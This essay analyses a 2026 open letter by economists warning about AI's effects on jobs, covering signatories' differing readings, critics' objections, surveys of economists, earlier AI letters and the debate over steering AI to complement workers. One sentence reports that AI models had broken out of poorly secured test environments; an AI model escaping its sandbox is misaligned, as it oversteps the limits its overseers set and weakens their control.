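| Reading of the letter | Public data on AI use | Equal taxation of labour and capital | Approval before release |
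|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham: bring clarity to a confusing situation | Yes | No, it adds little information | Only if the test results become public |
| Korinek: build institutions before the change arrives | A start | Partly | Yes, if the approving body is ready in time |
| Acemoglu: redirect AI towards helping workers | Not enough alone | Yes | No, a safe model can still replace workers |
| Kurz: design AI to augment people | Not enough alone | Partly, it rewards such designs | No, for the same reason |
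| Bengio: democratic choice over market forces | Helps voters choose | Yes, if legislators choose it | Yes, if legislators choose it |
| Catalini: keep AI open and competitive | Yes, if small developers can comply | Neutral | Probably not |

It is hard to tell whether Cowen would support even a policy as market-friendly as taxing wages and machines equally. He might welcome it for removing a distortion if the government cut taxes on wages, but object if it raised taxes on machines.

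The signatories disagree most about whether AI models should need approval before release. Such a requirement would be a "guardrail" in one natural sense of the word, but it would do nothing about the job displacement the letter warns of, because a regulator testing for safety has no reason to reject a model for being able to do a bookkeeper's job.

Public data is the one policy that none of these readings gives a strong reason to oppose, and many people who refused to sign could support it too. McAfee answered the call to understand the economics of AI with "Hell yeah!" and published his own edit of the letter, which kept that call but replaced the incentives, guardrails and institutions with "capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". If the signatories mainly agree on the need for better information, his version describes their common ground more accurately than the original.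 However, it would have lost the support of Acemoglu, who considered the ending the most important part.

### The refusal to sign something vague

Noah Smith declined to sign because he could find no policy in the letter and thought the organisers might later publish a second statement that did contain some. He thought few people would remember who had signed which, so signing the first would in effect lend his name to proposals he hadn't seen. He said he would consider signing if the organisers added specifics.

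His worry about careless readers is sound, since reporters had already changed "policymakers" to "governments". His worry about the organisers is more speculative, and it draws on his belief that the letter did contain one policy idea, and a bad one, steering. He described Acemoglu's plan as putting "him and his friends in charge of AI development". His post came out on 15 July, the same day Acemoglu told Cowen that he did not want a regulator to decide which AI was pro-worker.

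A signature also commits a person less than Smith feared. Kurz signed and immediately told a journalist his objections to the text. But those objections reached the readers of one newsletter, while anyone could see his name on the list.

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, was more suspicious of the letter than Smith but less sure that he would have refused to sign it. In a repost of Smith's essay, DeLong (2026) compared the letter to "some kind of marketing funnel for one faction's agenda". He argued that people who start by asking everyone to agree that something must be done usually have a specific proposal in mind that they can't yet win support for. He, Smith and Henderson all used the same joke from the British television comedy *Yes Minister* and its sequel, about politicians who reason that something must be done, and that this is something.

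DeLong admitted that he didn't know which faction or what agenda was involved. The drafting history doesn't help him much, because organisers who revise a text to win over a sceptic may be advancing his agenda or may just want his signature. Three of the four had also published a long research agenda the year before, which makes a hidden one seem less likely, though it consists of questions and not policies.

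DeLong said he wasn't sure he would have refused to sign "such a slender thing". He would have complained about the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, because he thinks upheavals on that scale have come about every thirty years since 1870. He also found "act now to understand" self-contradictory. In his view, thought should come first, then rough consensus, then action.

Brynjolfsson said he wanted more attention to AI's disruptive potential and better data, which partly answers both men. If that was all he wanted, the letter needed no hidden programme, but those aims don't explain the guardrails. During the 2025 dispute over the moratorium statement, the blogger Scott Alexander had defended such texts more generally, arguing that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The political scientist Dave Karpf thought the blandness of "We Must Act Now" was strategic.

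The second statement Smith expected does not seem to have appeared, at least not in the Stanford lab's news list. That somewhat weakens his objection, but also Alexander's defence, since the organisers haven't published the details either.

People other than the signatories may decide what the letter's terms mean. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* (2026) points out that senior academics and AI executives who want more research can already fund it, so a public letter makes most sense as a message to politicians. It argues that politicians will hear the urgency and miss the caveats. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already called for a moratorium on data centres in March, and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Either policy could be called a guardrail, and a signatory who disliked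 it would have to explain that they had meant a different kind.

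## What a list of signatures can show

The letter, signed by 16 Nobel laureates and by economists of both left and right, shows that experts take AI's economic effects seriously, but it doesn't establish that they forecast large-scale job displacement or want governments to intervene.

People who sign a letter called "We Must Act Now" usually take its subject seriously, but they may not think large-scale displacement is likely. Point 2 uses "could" twice, once for the transformation and once for the displacement. An economist could honestly sign while giving the transformation a 20% chance and, if it happens, large-scale displacement a 30% chance, which puts the chance of both at 6%.

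It is harder to tell whether signatories support intervention. Point 3 commits them to building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", which is incompatible with leaving AI alone, but it doesn't commit them to any particular kind of government action. Acemoglu, for example, wants public policy only in a supporting role.

The laureates' expertise also covers only part of the text. Point 1 is about what AI systems will be able to do, and an economist who won the prize for work on banking crises has to rely on computer scientists for that. The computer scientists have to rely on the economists about jobs and growth, so few people on the list can vouch for every step from better models to lost jobs. Cochrane complained on the Cato Institute's podcast that people who are good at training neural networks may know where AI is heading over the next year but have no special understanding of labour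 markets.

### The missing denominator

The organisers published the names of the people who signed, but not how many they had asked. The 16 laureates who signed would be nearly all of those asked if the organisers had approached 18, but a minority if they had approached 40. The letter took no side in an election, yet it attracted fewer laureates than the 2024 letter supporting Kamala Harris's economic policies, which had 23. Outsiders can't tell whether the laureates who didn't sign disagreed with this letter, never opened the email, or never received one.

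A few refusals are public because people such as McAfee and Smith wrote essays about them, but most people who decline to sign something don't write about it.

Signatories also influence one another. Anyone who signed after 13 July could see that 16 laureates had already signed, which made signing much safer. Some of the well-known signatories also work together. MIT's Stone Center, which studies inequality and the future of work, announced that its co-directors, Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor, had signed. The three share much of the same theory, so their signatures together provide little more evidence than one would. FEE's article warns against treating consensus as proof, and a standard result in statistics partly supports this warning.

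Suppose that *n* people each estimate how much AI will change the economy, that they are equally accurate, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.2 (an invented figure), 16 laureates count as four independent experts, 200 signatories as 4.9, and 3,000 as 4.99. At that value, expanding the list from 200 names to 3,000 added almost nothing. If *r* were 0.1, the original 200 would count as nearly ten. The best argument for caring about the letter's political range is that people who start from different theories are less likely to be wrong in the same way, which would lower *r*. But the economists on the list, whatever their politics, mostly learn what AI can do from the same few laboratories and published tests.

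### When a sceptic signs

By signing, The Next Web argued, the sceptics had "blinked". Bourne raised a similar reading on the Cato podcast, comparing the market-leaning signatories to Nixon going to China. (President Nixon's record as an anti-communist made his 1972 visit to Beijing more persuasive than the same trip by a dove would have been.)

Bayes' rule shows when this reasoning works. A reader updates on a signature by multiplying the prior odds of a claim by the chance that this person would sign if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would sign if it were false. All numbers below are invented. The reader initially gives a 20% probability to the claim that an AI transformation on the scale the letter describes is coming, and assumes that experts can see some of the evidence for or against it.

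| Who signs what | Chance of signing if the claim is true | Chance of signing if it is false | Ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believer signs any warning | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| A sceptic signs a demanding text | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| A sceptic signs an easy text | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |

A believer's signature is almost worthless as evidence, because the believer would have signed anyway. A sceptic's signature can raise a reader's confidence in the letter's claims from 20% to 50%, but only if the text is hard for a sceptic to accept. If the text is easy to accept, most of that effect disappears.

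"We Must Act Now" was a fairly easy letter to sign. The political scientist Dave Karpf asked what academic economist would disagree that AI might keep improving, that this might affect the economy, and that economists should think about it. Acemoglu signed only after the organisers had revised the draft. LeCun signed in July, but in October he declined to sign a more demanding letter from Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and other researchers. They wanted the most advanced models to start out completely cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. LeCun said that recent incidents, in which models had broken out of poorly secured test environments, came mainly from engineering mistakes. The October letter was about safety rather than jobs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests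 that he gave up little by signing in July.

A sceptic's comments in an interview are usually better evidence than their signature. Acemoglu's admission that recent progress had surprised him should raise a reader's confidence in the forecast more than his signature does. Cowen's modest forecast for productivity should lower that confidence a little.

Refusals to sign can also be informative. McAfee wouldn't sign, even though he found "may" and "could" too timid. His refusal isn't evidence against the forecast, since he accepts a stronger version of it, but it is some evidence that the call to steer AI is harder to agree with than the forecast.

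### Asking economists directly

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask, count the people who answer, and record both yes and no answers.

Five weeks before the letter, the Wall Street Journal published a survey of 16 economists, only five of whom expected a net loss of jobs. Jason Furman was presumably one of the 16, because Harvard lists the resulting article, *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026), among his publications. He then signed the letter, which was compatible with any answer to the survey, since displaced workers can find other jobs.

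The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers contacted 4,866 economists, AI company staff and policy researchers between October 2025 and February 2026. Only 147 of them, or 3%, completed the questionnaire, which took about eight hours and paid $100 an hour. After removing people who didn't fit their criteria, the researchers had 69 economists. They had invited every Nobel laureate in economics and other prominent names, but just two of the 69 came from that group. The survey, unlike the letter, reports how many people were asked, but it includes almost no economists as famous as those who signed the letter.

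A 3% response rate also creates a selection problem. The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent. But people who find AI exciting or alarming may be more willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire about it, and the researchers couldn't correct for that.

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and a 61% chance that progress would be moderate or rapid. Yet their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual official projections. Even if progress were rapid, they expected growth of about 3.5% a year by the late 2040s. They also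 expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of that drop, or roughly ten million jobs.

Most people would call ten million lost jobs large-scale displacement, and a 14% chance of that is reason enough to take it seriously. But the letter calls the possible transformation "unprecedented", while the economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario all had American precedents. The median growth forecast, for example, was comparable to growth after the Second World War. The growth forecasts ranged widely, however, from 1% a year to 7%.

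Cunningham, one of the letter's organisers, wrote in 2025 that economists disagree about AI's effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. In the same survey, Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was instead over what very capable AI would do to the economy. If that is right, point 1 was easy to agree on, and the letter's "could" hides the main dispute in point 2.

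72% of the economists supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a government job guarantee. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which helped run the survey, added that 46% opposed a tax on computing power. Support for intervention therefore varied by policy. None of the six policies in the survey aimed to make AI complement workers, so the survey did not test the central idea of point 3. It closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since then.

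Three later polls asked narrower questions. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. (The centre gives more weight to more confident answers.) More than half, however, thought AI would hurt the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers. Acemoglu was uncertain on that question, and wrote that the evidence outside coding was "scant".

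Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website, sponsored a poll in July, the month of the letter. Of the economists and labour-market experts who answered, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, 35% expected a net gain, and 13% expected no effect. Only 4% expected AI to transform productivity within three years. In October the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, a small majority expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all of the G20 countries, and the results suggested that AI would not cause mass unemployment.

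The polls differ in panel and time span, but a smaller share of economists expected the larger harms. About half of Indeed's panel expected at least a mild drag on employment, five of the Wall Street Journal's 16 expected net job losses, and fewer than one in ten on the Clark Center's panel expected a substantial rise in unemployment. None of these polls measured displacement in the letter's broad sense, so they don't refute its warning. They do show that it would be a mistake to read the letter as the economics profession's forecast of mass unemployment.

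### Who gains from the warning

Probably about one in eight of the initial signatories worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, and critics asked what those companies stood to gain. Cochrane suggested that AI companies are losing money and want to attract investors, so it helps them if eminent people say that AI will be enormously powerful. Cochrane also suggested that regulation can keep rivals out, which matters to companies with very large fixed costs. A company that had put $100 billion into a model with a half-life of about six months, in Cochrane's example, would not want a rival to build on its ideas and undercut it before it had earned the money back.

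Bourne was thinking mainly of rules that would require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Suppose approval costs $20 million. A company with 100 million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, while a start-up with one million would pay $20. The large company may object to the rule publicly and still benefit from it.

The two motives relate to different parts of the letter. Points 1 and 2 would appeal to an investor. The fixed-cost argument applies only to guardrails that are expensive for newcomers, and the letter includes no proposal for them.

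Karpf's suspicion is broader. He argues that Silicon Valley relies on "futurity", a shared sense of which companies and technologies look like the future. Share prices depend on it, so AI companies need a steady supply of stories about astonishing progress. When a couple of months pass without one, he says, someone produces another manifesto or open letter. He thinks the wording of this letter hardly mattered, because the title and a list of laureates that included several sceptics were enough to get headlines. He wishes journalists would stop falling for such letters.

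That plausibly explains why 88 mild words received so much coverage, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the letter exists. Karpf gives no evidence that an AI company planned it, and three of the four organisers didn't work for one. His theory also predicts such letters when progress seems to be slowing down, but Acemoglu was saying that same week that it had sped up. Two months later, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, signed a letter about AI's dangers to humanity. They wrote that AI's abilities in mathematics, their own field, had persuaded them not to dismiss such warnings as "hype", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. Karpf could reply that he accepts that the models have improved and only doubts that they will transform the economy, which mathematicians can't settle.

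The professors have interests too. Karpf called the letter "a request for research funding", and Cochrane pointed out that the Stanford lab behind the letter already does little except produce papers on AI. He asked what market failure was preventing such research.

A signature is weaker evidence for a claim when the signer has an interest in it, though the interest doesn't make the claim false. The same is true of a believer's signature, because a person who would have signed in any case gives a reader little information by signing. It is sensible to set those names aside and look at the rest. If all 55 company and laboratory signatories in Diário de Notícias's count were on the initial list, about 145 names remain, among them Stiglitz, Krugman and Acemoglu. Some of the 145 have smaller ties to the industry, as Agrawal does, but it is hard to see what Ben Bernanke gains from a higher valuation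 for OpenAI or a grant to study it.

Dean Ball's signature is difficult to classify. He is a former Trump adviser and a critic of earlier AI regulation, so he looks like a valuable sceptic. But six days after the release, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) described him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. A reader who counts his signature as evidence of political breadth should also give it less weight because of his job.

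### Earlier letters

| Letter | Demand | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy, 2015 | Changes to education, infrastructure, immigration and other policies, plus research | Economists and technology executives | No reform clearly due to it |
| Pause, March 2023 | Six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI researchers and technology figures, including Elon Musk | No pause |
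| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | AI researchers and the heads of the leading laboratories | Wide attention |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Scientists and public figures across politics, but not the heads of the leading laboratories | No ban |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Independent safety standards and limits on companies' influence over the rules | Unions, religious groups, and politicians and commentators of left and right | Nothing clearly due to it so far |

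Brynjolfsson and McAfee both helped write the 2015 letter, the closest predecessor of "We Must Act Now". It covered digital technology in general, but it was more specific than the new letter about which areas of policy its signatories wanted to change. Eleven years later, Brynjolfsson again asked for research into technology's effects on workers, in less detail, and McAfee declined to sign the new letter.

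The pause letter called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and it failed. Karpf points out that today's models are far more powerful than that. The extinction statement contained no such specific demand, so it is hard to tell whether it worked. It may have helped make AI safety a respectable subject, and Britain held an international summit on it five months later. But by then governments had other reasons to be interested in AI, including ChatGPT's popularity.

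The superintelligence statement is evidence that a precise text can attract as broad a coalition as a vague one. It demanded outright prohibition, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, among its supporters. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised both this statement and the pause letter, counts about 134,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement. Ball, who criticised the statement's lack of detail before signing "We Must Act Now", debated it with the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast.

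*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is more detailed still. It calls for a way to find out why an AI system caused harm, and for systems that do the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers to owe their clients the same duties. Yet The Verge listed Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former national security adviser Susan Rice among its signatories. Tegmark had first invited participants to a private meeting, so this broad support followed a good deal of discussion.

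The letter's vagueness does seem to have brought in company employees and free-market economists. A chief economist at an AI company would find it awkward to sign a demand for a ban on the company's main goal, or for limits on its influence over regulators. Cowen would probably have signed neither. But because the letter is vague, nobody can say what its signatories would support next. In September 2026 six laureates, including Acemoglu, Krugman and Stiglitz, endorsed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, according to Common Dreams' *Nobel-Winning Economists Say California Billionaire Tax Could Be ‘Turning Point’*. That is far fewer than the AI letter's 16, and outsiders again don't know how many laureates the organisers asked, but Californians who read the tax letter know how its signatories want people to vote.

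## Steering AI to complement workers

Critics have attacked the letter's closing call to steer AI more than any other part. That call is based on a theory of how machines affect wages, which Acemoglu has worked on for years with the economist Pascual Restrepo.

### Automation and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo think of production as a long list of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest. New technology then affects workers in three steps:

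1. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Companies need less labour for the same output, and workers' share of income falls.
2. The machines cut costs. If prices fall too, customers buy more, and companies need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
3. Technology also creates tasks that didn't exist before. Where people are better at these than machines, labour recovers some of what it lost.

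Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued that the changes needed to offset automation had been "notably absent" for three decades. They thought AI would probably make this worse, though it didn't have to.

A little arithmetic shows when automation hurts. The average wage equals workers' share of income multiplied by output per worker:

*w* = *s* × (*Y* / *L*)

Here *w* is the average wage, *s* is labour's share of income, *Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers. Suppose production takes 100 tasks, each accounting for the same share of spending, and people do 60 of them. Workers then get 60% of income. If companies automate six of those tasks, workers' share drops to 54%, a tenth less, so the average wage rises only if output per worker goes up by more than 11%. Wages would rise by 17% if output per worker went up by 30%, but fall by 5.5% if it went up by 5%.

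Acemoglu and Restrepo call the last case *so-so automation*, in which machines displace workers but are barely more productive than the people they replaced. Self-checkout lines and computerised airline phone agents, two examples in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*, seem to fit. So workers can have more to fear from a mediocre machine than from a brilliant one that takes over the same tasks. (A brilliant one would probably take over more of them.)

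In this model, higher output can raise wages, but only new tasks can restore workers' share of income. In the example above, people would need 15 new tasks to make up for losing six, because each new task also adds to the total. They would then do 69 of 115 tasks, or 60%.

Some historical evidence suggests that technology creates new tasks on a large scale. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that hadn't existed in 1940. Data science is one of the newest. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000.

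But the new tasks don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work appeared in factories and offices, where machines were also taking over existing work. After 1980, new work appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which a displaced clerk or machine operator without a degree often couldn't get.

Economists disagree about how much automation has reduced workers' share of income. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016, and that its share of national income fell from 58% to 52%. Cowen's figures show a much smaller drop, from 62% to 60%, because they count pay in company shares as income from work. On Conversations with Tyler, he also cited a new study of France that found no harm to labour's share. Acemoglu hadn't read it, but said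 the evidence from individual companies and industries was very clear, while the picture for a whole economy was more complicated.

Cowen's more important objection for steering was that the new tasks often come from machines and computers too. Acemoglu agreed completely. If the same computer can eliminate one job and create another, a policymaker can't simply discourage one kind of machine and subsidise another.

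### The Turing trap

Brynjolfsson reached a similar conclusion by considering workers' bargaining power. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* that thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs have pursued human-like machines ever since, explicitly or not. He expects great benefits from such machines, including soaring productivity and more leisure. But he also argues that as machines get better at replacing people, workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever owns the machines.

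A technician can ask for a raise and threaten to leave when a hospital needs her to run its scanner. She loses that bargaining power if the scanner runs itself, even if the scanner has made the hospital much richer.

Brynjolfsson worries that people whose work nobody needs will be badly placed to insist that the government tax the hospital's owners and share the proceeds, as a supporter of automation might propose. That is why he calls it a trap. His argument doesn't depend on the machines being so-so, since an excellent imitation of a worker weakens her position more than a poor one does.

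Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is an unambitious goal. Many of the most powerful AI systems are very unlike people, and a machine that copies a person mostly lets a company do its existing work at a lower cost.

Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson still disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. But in an August interview, Acemoglu said he was pleased that Brynjolfsson had increasingly called for redirecting AI, which had been Acemoglu's own "bugbear for almost two decades" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

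### The bank tellers

In an August 2026 article for the Costa Rican newspaper El Financiero, two other signatories, Mark Esposito and Aurélie Jean, described complementing people as a strategy for creating markets. Esposito is a professor of technology policy and chief economist of the company micro1, and Jean runs a medical AI start-up. In their view, AI complements people when it makes more things worth doing. If it made legal advice much cheaper, for example, lawyers could serve many people who now go without. AI substitutes for people when it just moves their existing tasks to a machine.

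Their main historical example is the automated teller machine (ATM). The economist James Bessen found in the data that ATMs reduced the number of tellers in a branch from about 20 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers kept growing. Yet people have long assumed that ATMs wiped out bank tellers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) recalls that President Obama used ATMs in 2011 to illustrate how businesses manage with fewer workers.

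When the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, banks needed 54% more branches to keep the total number of tellers level (20/13 = 1.54). *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that the number of urban branches rose by a little over 40% between 1988 and 2004. With a 40% rise, a city that began with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers would have ended up with 140 branches and 1,820 tellers, a 9% loss of teller jobs.

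Yet the national total rose from around 500,000 tellers in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, according to Bessen's figures as given by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. Those numbers cover the whole country and a longer period, so they don't contradict the urban ones, but cheaper city branches can't be the whole explanation. ATMs also account for only part of the 40%, because deregulation at the time allowed banks to open more branches.

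The number of tellers then fell sharply as customers started banking online and stopped visiting branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, more than 40% below the 2010 figure if the two counts are comparable, and projects 294,500 for 2035. Oks blames the iPhone, arguing that the ATM was an attempt "to fit capital into a labor-shaped hole", while the phone made the teller's job irrelevant (quoted in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*).

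Esposito and Jean report that teller numbers grew for decades but leave out the later fall. Their example also fits poorly with their view that an AI system that only automates existing work should count as a failure. An ATM would have failed that test when it was installed, because tellers already handed out cash, yet ATMs are their best example of a technology that expanded an occupation. Acemoglu might put more weight on how the remaining tellers' work changed afterwards, as they spent less time counting cash and more time advising customers.

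### The case for steering

Even Esposito and Jean don't think markets will expand in the right way on their own. They write that the letter would have been unnecessary if markets did. The full argument for steering has three premises: AI could develop in different directions, private incentives favour replacing workers too much, and policy can correct this.

**The direction of AI development is open.** Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides untrained people through a repair, so the airline no longer has to pay for expertise. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults and fills in the paperwork. A third trains mechanics to work on spacecraft, where there are few existing workers to undercut. Engineers could build all three with similar technology, but the tools would affect mechanics' pay very differently.

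As an example, Acemoglu told Conversations with Tyler that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, created many new tasks by redesigning jobs when they brought in robots. American carmakers did this less.

It is harder to tell which tools to encourage. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they think only technologies that create new tasks clearly qualify. An electric cable stripper speeds up an electrician's usual work but might lower the price of that work. A pulse oximeter helps a medical technician check blood oxygen without a laboratory, but it may hurt the people who used to do the test.

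The economist Joshua Gans found this exasperating. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he pointed out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people expertise also makes it less valuable. Schools do the same. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, but nobody calls universal education anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker, but that makes their definition a poor guide to what a government should encourage.

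Steering the people who develop AI won't be enough if much depends on how employers use it, as Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples suggest. An AI assistant for custodial workers, built by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, advises cleaners and checks their work. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the assistant potentially pro-worker and Flex not, though they guess that the two are technologically much alike. They admit they can't say whether employers will eventually find the assistant more profitable as a surveillance tool.

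The premise also depends on what AI can't do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that a tool for automation has to be nearly flawless, while a tool for collaboration only has to help. Since AI makes mistakes, they think it will more often be useful as a collaborator. This is a good argument as long as AI stays unreliable. In August Acemoglu was still telling Fortune that the models needed "a lot of detailed babysitting", but he also praised their progress in coding and mathematical proofs. If AI could learn each new task about as quickly as people, the third step of the task model would no longer hold, however well policymakers had steered the technology.

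**Private incentives favour replacing too many workers.** An employer usually adopts a machine when it saves money, and that is often good for everybody. The argument made by Acemoglu and colleagues depends on cases where adopting the machine benefits the employer but harms society.

The clearest one involves workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a company pays a worker $70,000 a year, and her next-best job would pay $50,000, which is what her work is worth there. Software can do her job equally well for $60,000 a year. The company saves $10,000 by replacing her, but she loses $20,000, so together they are $10,000 worse off. In effect, the economy has spent $60,000 on software to free up labour worth $50,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn such a premium.

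Managers may also automate to weaken a union. Developers have reasons to favor automation too, since companies that already sell automation software have the staff and customers for more of it, and start-ups often build what the big companies want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to the culture of the field, in which AI researchers regard machines that outdo people at everything as the highest goal.

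Esposito and Jean offer a simpler explanation. The savings from replacing a worker are easy to value, finance and explain. A tool that lets people do something new takes longer to pay off, and its benefits are spread more widely, so the investor may capture only part of them.

These are plausible reasons for a bias, but nobody seems to have measured it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call their view an "informal assessment" and say that no authoritative estimates exist. Some of their examples count against it. The electrical company Schneider Electric built an assistant that reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that speaks to customers for couriers with hearing impairments. The chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others, and they went on to outperform the others. The economists mention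 no policy that pushed either company to do this.

**Policy can correct this.** The February 2026 paper is the latest full version of the three economists' programme. According to Mint, it adds antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise to their 2023 proposals. Acemoglu restated the general case in *Nature* on 21 August, five weeks after the letter. The table lists the programme's nine levers. The last column matches each one to the problem it would address, a link the paper doesn't always make.

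| Lever | What the government would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Buy and pay for AI that supports nurses, teachers and similar workers | Too little demand for such tools |
| Expertise in government | Set up an AI division to advise other agencies | Officials who can't judge what they buy |
| Research grants | Fund research on how people and AI work well together | Research whose benefits one company can't capture |
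| Prizes | Let developers compete for public money | Wasteful public spending |
| Tax | Tax labour and training like equipment and software | A tax code that rewards automation |
| Antitrust | Examine mergers and predatory pricing more strictly | Start-ups that follow the biggest companies |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say and limit intrusive monitoring | Technology that shifts power to employers |
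| Ownership of expertise | Give people rights over work used to train AI | Companies that use expertise without paying for it |
| Licensing | Let nurses, paralegals and others do more | Professions that keep out newly capable workers |

Gans complained that the list contains unobjectionable policies with no obvious link to a bias in the market. His criticism seems right about prizes and government expertise, which are ways to carry out a policy and don't correct a bias. But it is unfair to the tax proposal, which would remove a clear distortion.

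The policies also differ in how strongly they would steer AI. Equal taxation would only remove the tax system's bias towards automation. Government purchasing could have much more influence, because public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023 and public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. Research grants are small by comparison, with the federal government spending about $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024.

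### Watt and the radiologists

Noah Smith's main objection is that inventors don't know how people will use their inventions. He wrote on Noahpinion that James Watt couldn't have predicted most of the applications of steam power in 1765, so he couldn't have known whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. The problem is worse for more general technologies.

Experts can also be wrong about a single occupation. Smith gives the example of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who forecast that AI would soon make human radiologists unnecessary. Hiring and salaries for radiologists boomed instead, because AI complemented them. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) likewise argues that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs in ways no plan can foresee.

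The example of bank tellers supports Smith's argument even better than that of radiologists. A government that wanted to protect tellers in 1990 would have worried about ATMs and could hardly have foreseen the threat from phones. The engineers who later designed the iPhone weren't trying to replace bank workers.

One good reply from supporters of steering is that some of the policies don't require a forecast. A legislator can tax wages and software equally without knowing whether AI will complement radiologists.

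It is also much easier to find out whether a tool helps someone do her job than what it will do to her wages in ten years. Researchers can give an AI system to some nurses and not to others and compare their decisions. The results aren't obvious in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which people and AI together did better than either alone, and others in which they did worse. The Atlantic warns in particular about tools that try to automate a task and fail, because they interfere with the expertise of the person who has to step in. Researchers funded by a grant programme could find out which designs work without having to predict the future of nursing.

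Smith's objection probably holds against the stronger idea of steering, in which a government picks lines of AI research because they will raise wages, and neither reply answers it. Even Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give only a "tentative" yes when they ask whether a search tool already in use at the US patent office is pro-worker. The answer depends on whether examiners use the time they save to study applications more deeply or to get through more of them.

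### Who would choose

Smith also doubts that anyone is qualified to steer AI. He imagines "mandarins in a room somewhere" trying to judge the economic effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. He expects them to hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random, which would add uncertainty to innovation without protecting workers.

Even without the regulator that Acemoglu rejects, his programme would require officials to decide which AI tools Medicare pays for and which research proposals get grants.

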